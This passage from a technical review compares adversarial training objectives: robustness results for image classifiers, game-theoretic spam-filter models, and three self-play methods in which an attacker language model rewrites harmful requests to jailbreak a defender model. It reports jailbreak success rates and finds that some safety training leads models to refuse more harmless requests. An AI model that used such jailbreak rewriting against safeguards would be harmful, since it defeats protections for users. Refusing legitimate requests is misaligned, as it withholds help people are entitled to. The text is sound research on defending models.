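| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 49.20% → 48.70% | 45.27% → 45.25% |

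The networks trained with BETA barely declined. The measured decline of the other networks depends on the attack. The PGD-trained network lost 6.5 points under 40-step PGD but only 1.7 under APGD. APGD is normally the stronger attack, yet it caused fewer errors than PGD on that network's last checkpoint, so at least one of these measurements is an unreliable estimate of robustness.

BETA adds little robustness over ordinary PGD training when the trainer keeps the best checkpoint. Accuracy under APGD is 44.3% for ten-step BETA and 44.4% for PGD training, although the BETA network is 1.7 points more accurate on unaltered images.

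Something other than the change in the attacker's loss may have prevented the decline. Ten-step BETA takes 90 gradient steps per image during training, compared with 10 for PGD, and considers every wrong class. Training against cross-entropy attacks that also target each wrong class in turn, with the same number of steps, could separate the effect of the loss from these other differences. The results also call for caution because the trained networks were tested with APGD rather than the full AutoAttack, which later found many errors in the MMA network.

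BETA also wastes much of its computation, because it trains on only one of the nine perturbations it finds. Robey and colleagues derive a version that trains on all nine and gives more weight to those where the wrong class has a larger lead over the correct one.

### Spam senders with their own costs

Separate objectives are easier to justify when the attacker has interests of its own. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, model a spam filter and the people who send email as players in a leader-follower game. The filter's operator moves first and minimises a classification loss plus a penalty on large weights. The senders then change their emails to minimise the average of:

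log(1 + eᶻ) + (ρ/2) × (ℓ2 size of the change)²

Here z is the changed email's score, which is positive if the filter calls it spam, and ρ sets how large the penalty for changes is. This is the penalty form of an attack. A single player represents all senders, including legitimate ones. The filter's operator and the senders both want legitimate email to get through, so their interests conflict only over spam.

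For a linear filter, the best change to each email is a step against the filter's weights. The step is longest for emails that the filter confidently blocks. With weights of (3, 4) and ρ = 10, for example, the sender lowers a score of 2 to about 0.46 but a score of −3 only to about −3.11. The sender may stop short of the decision boundary, because the penalty for changing the email further may outweigh the benefit of a lower score.

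Brückner and Scheffer saw the same difference in their experiments. In the setting that penalized changes least, the model's sender added 14.6 words to the average spam email and deleted 17.6. It added only 1.4 words to the average legitimate email and deleted 1.6.

They compared this with a zero-sum version in which the sender's loss is the negative of the filter's loss. A sender with that goal would also try to make legitimate email look like spam, which real senders have no reason to do. Brückner and Scheffer rewrite this sender's problem as maximising the filter's loss with a limit on how much each email can change, which is a fixed-budget attack.

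In a third version, the players move at the same time. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, look for a Nash equilibrium. If there are several equilibria and each side plays its part of a different one, both can do arbitrarily badly, so the researchers sought conditions that guarantee exactly one. Brückner and Scheffer had earlier claimed to prove such conditions, but a 2011 preprint by all three, with the same title, reports that Kanzow found a flaw in the proof. The corrected result requires the penalties on the filter's weights and the sender's changes to be large enough. In tests, repeated runs still reached the same equilibrium when the penalties fell short of the requirement by a factor of four, but not always at a factor of eight or more.

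#### Tests on later email

The 2011 comparison of all these filters used about 480,000 emails in four collections, the oldest from 1999 and the newest from 2010. The collections came from an email provider, public mailing lists combined with trapped spam, the researchers' own mail and a standard test set. Brückner and Scheffer trained each filter 20 times on 400 of the oldest emails and tested it on the later ones, divided into 20 consecutive periods per collection. They scored the filters by F-measure, which combines the share of blocked messages that are spam with the share of spam that gets blocked.

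The table gives the number of periods, out of 80, in which the filter on the left did significantly better or worse than the one at the top. The two ordinary filters are a support vector machine (SVM) and logistic regression. Invar-SVM is another filter designed for the worst case.

| Filter | SVM | Logistic regression | Zero-sum leader-follower filter | Invar-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader-follower, sender with own costs | 69 better, 6 worse | 57 better, 5 worse | 48 better, 9 worse | 30 better, 18 worse |
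| Simultaneous moves, sender with own costs | 72 better, 0 worse | 72 better, 0 worse | 57 better, 2 worse | 40 better, 6 worse |
| Zero-sum leader-follower | 50 better, 8 worse | 29 better, 0 worse | | 10 better, 39 worse |

Of the results in this section, these come closest to testing payoffs directly, because the first and third filters use the same loss for the defender and differ mainly in what they assume the sender wants. Of those two, the non-zero-sum filter did better far more often. The order of moves mattered less. Between the first two filters, the leader-follower one was significantly better in 16 periods and worse in 14.

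The size of the advantage depends on the worst-case filter used for comparison, though. Invar-SVM performed much better than the zero-sum leader-follower filter and came closer to the non-zero-sum filters. In the 2011 preprint, the filter based on logistic regression and simultaneous moves beat a worst-case method other than Invar-SVM in 22 periods and lost in 4. In the published 2012 version, it beat Invar-SVM in 57 periods and lost in 5.

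The test used real spam, which makes it more convincing than a test on attacks generated by the model. But email also changes for reasons unrelated to filters, and a filter designed for changed spam might work better after any such change. The advantage almost disappeared on the standard test set, which covers only a few months, and it shrank with more training data.

Preparing for an active sender also makes a filter perform worse if the sender turns out to be passive. When nobody changed the messages in the provider's email, Brückner and colleagues found an F-measure of 0.957 for ordinary logistic regression and 0.924 for the version that expects an active sender. When a simulated sender made the changes that the model predicts, the ordinary filter fell to 0.912 and the other scored 0.925.

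A defender who uses this model has to estimate the sender's costs instead of a perturbation budget. Brückner and colleagues tried to choose ρ using somewhat newer email held back from training. The value of ρ hardly affected the results on that email but strongly affected them later, so the held-back email was little help in choosing it.

### Language models trained against each other

Three recent projects apply the same idea to the safety training of language models. An attacker model rewrites a harmful or harmless request without changing its purpose. A defender model answers, and another model judges the result. The defender should decline harmful requests and help with harmless ones.

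In these games, the attacker may rewrite a request completely, and no norm measures how far the new wording is from the old. The games are therefore evidence about which payoffs to give the players, but they can't help anyone choose between the smallest-perturbation and fixed-budget formulations.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, which first appeared in 2025 and uses one model as both attacker and defender. The defender gets a reward for giving a harmless answer and for correctly choosing whether to refuse, and the attacker gets a reward when the defender fails at either. The theoretical game is zero-sum, but in training both sides also get a reward for correct formatting, and the attacker gets one for preserving the request's purpose, so the rewards no longer add up to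 zero.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that safety games are inherently non-zero-sum. Their method, AdvGame, dates from December 2025 and uses separate models for the two roles. They object that a zero-sum attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer. In AdvGame the attacker instead wants the answer that would have been right for the opposite kind of request. The table simplifies the difference:

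| Request | Defender's answer | Good for the defender? | Good for a zero-sum attacker? | Good for AdvGame's attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | safe alternative information | yes | no | no |
| Harmful | complies | no | yes | yes |
| Harmful | gibberish | no | yes | no |
| Harmless | helps | yes | no | no |
| Harmless | declines | no | yes | yes |
| Harmless | gibberish | no | yes | no |

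AdvGame's objection applies less clearly to Self-RedTeam, whose judge only labels whether an answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. If the judge labels gibberish as neither, a defender that answers a harmless request with gibberish gets the full reward, so the attacker has no reason to cause it. Rewarding gibberish is also a flaw, but it comes from what the judge measures. A zero-sum game with a better judge of helpfulness would penalise the defender for gibberish, and the objection would then apply in full.

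In *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026), the players are also separate models, but the safety payoffs stay zero-sum, and the only addition is a formatting reward for the attacker. Wen and colleagues treat the game as sequential, where the attacker chooses a prompt and the defender then responds to it.

#### What the equilibrium guarantees assume

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum game, the defender's answers to every prompt are safe. They assume that a refusal always scores 0 and count any score of 0 or more as safe. The defender can score 0 by refusing everything, so its equilibrium score can't be negative. If some prompt gave the defender a negative score on average, the attacker would switch to it, so no such prompt exists at equilibrium.

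This argument depends on the game being zero-sum. An attacker with other goals might have no reason to send the prompt that produces a harmful answer, and the defender would then have no reason to correct that answer.

Wen and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the defender to respond optimally to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Game theorists call this a subgame-perfect equilibrium. If refusing scores at least 0 on every prompt, an optimal defender never gives an answer that scores below 0. This result covers each answer, not just the average. Since the proof doesn't use the attacker's payoff, the result would also hold in a non-zero-sum game.

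Neither guarantee ensures a useful model, because a defender that refuses everything satisfies both. Both also assume that the judge's scores are correct and that the players reach an exact equilibrium. Liu and colleagues say reaching one is difficult in practice, and Wen and colleagues call it generally intractable for large models. For AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues show that a single equilibrium exists if each player can choose its responses to each input independently and is penalized for moving away from its original model. That result doesn't establish that the equilibrium is safe.

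#### Measured safety and usefulness

All three projects trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The table shows how often the model gave a harmful answer to adversarial harmful requests from two test sets, WildJailbreak and DAN. It also shows how often the model answered WildJailbreak's harmless but suspicious-looking requests, and the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness.

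| Source and model | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, DAN | Harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: original | 86.4% | 39.0% | 99.2% | 33.4% |
| Liu and colleagues: Self-RedTeam | 48.9% | 22.2% | 97.9% | 34.9% |
| Paulus and colleagues: original | 69.6% | 36.3% | 100.0% | 29.9% |
| Paulus and colleagues: Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 36.3% | 98.4% | 28.6% |
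| Paulus and colleagues: AdvGame | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% | 27.6% |
| Wen and colleagues: original | 70.1% | 32.7% | 99.2% | 33.7% |
| Wen and colleagues: Self-RedTeam | 44.2% | 32.3% | 98.0% | 34.3% |
| Wen and colleagues: MAGIC | 19.8% | 4.3% | 96.8% | 33.2% |

The original model's results differ by up to 17 points between papers, so only rows from the same source are comparable. Both later papers confirmed that Self-RedTeam helps on WildJailbreak, but neither found a meaningful improvement on DAN. They tested released versions of the model, which may differ from the one in the 2026 paper.

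Tests by Paulus and colleagues suggest that much of AdvGame's large lead over Self-RedTeam comes from how they trained the models rather than from the non-zero-sum payoffs. In the full version, the judge compares two answers instead of scoring each separately, and the models generate their training examples using a moving average of their recent parameters. The next table shows how often the models gave harmful answers on three test sets and their scores on Arena-Hard, another test of helpfulness.

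| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 52.2% |
| AdvGame, training method closest to Self-RedTeam's | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% | 51.5% |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3% |
| Full AdvGame, judge scores answers separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3% |
| Full AdvGame, no moving average | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6% |

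Without the moving average, AdvGame keeps its non-zero-sum payoffs but does worse than Self-RedTeam on HarmBench and WildJailbreak. The AdvGame version closest to Self-RedTeam beats it by about 2, 19 and 5 points on the three safety tests. But even that version changes both the payoffs and the separation between the two models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the payoffs.

MAGIC gives a further reason for doubt, since it kept the safety payoffs zero-sum and still made the model much safer than Self-RedTeam did. Its lead may be partly due to the judge, because Wen and colleagues used the same model, Qwen3Guard, to reward the defender in training and to score it in these tests. When they used GPT-4o as the judge and attacks that adapt to the defender, MAGIC had a smaller lead. One of these attacks, PAIR, succeeded 25.3% of the time against MAGIC, 31.9% against Self-RedTeam and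 44.4% against the original model.

Some of the safety gains come with more refusals or less helpful answers. When Paulus and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with AdvGame, the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests it answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, although its Arena-Hard score rose from 33.6% to 41.0%. When they reproduced Self-RedTeam on the same model, it answered 72.8% of those requests. Liu and colleagues report 93.6% for their own Self-RedTeam model, so the reproduction may have left out something important, such as the optional extra training on ordinary conversations. MAGIC hardly changed the smaller Qwen model's AlpacaEval score, but it lowered the 14-billion-parameter version's score from 38.1% to 31.0%.

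The effect of training the attacker on safety also differs between projects. In Self-RedTeam's tests on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, 50.5% of answers on WildJailbreak were harmful after training against fixed attacks, compared with 37.2% when the attacker kept learning. For AdvGame on the smaller model, the figures were 16.6% and 8.5%. With MAGIC, the rate was lower for a fixed attacker, at 12.7%, than for one that kept learning, at 19.8%. But the defender trained against the fixed attacker was less useful, answering only 81.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 94.5% for the full method.
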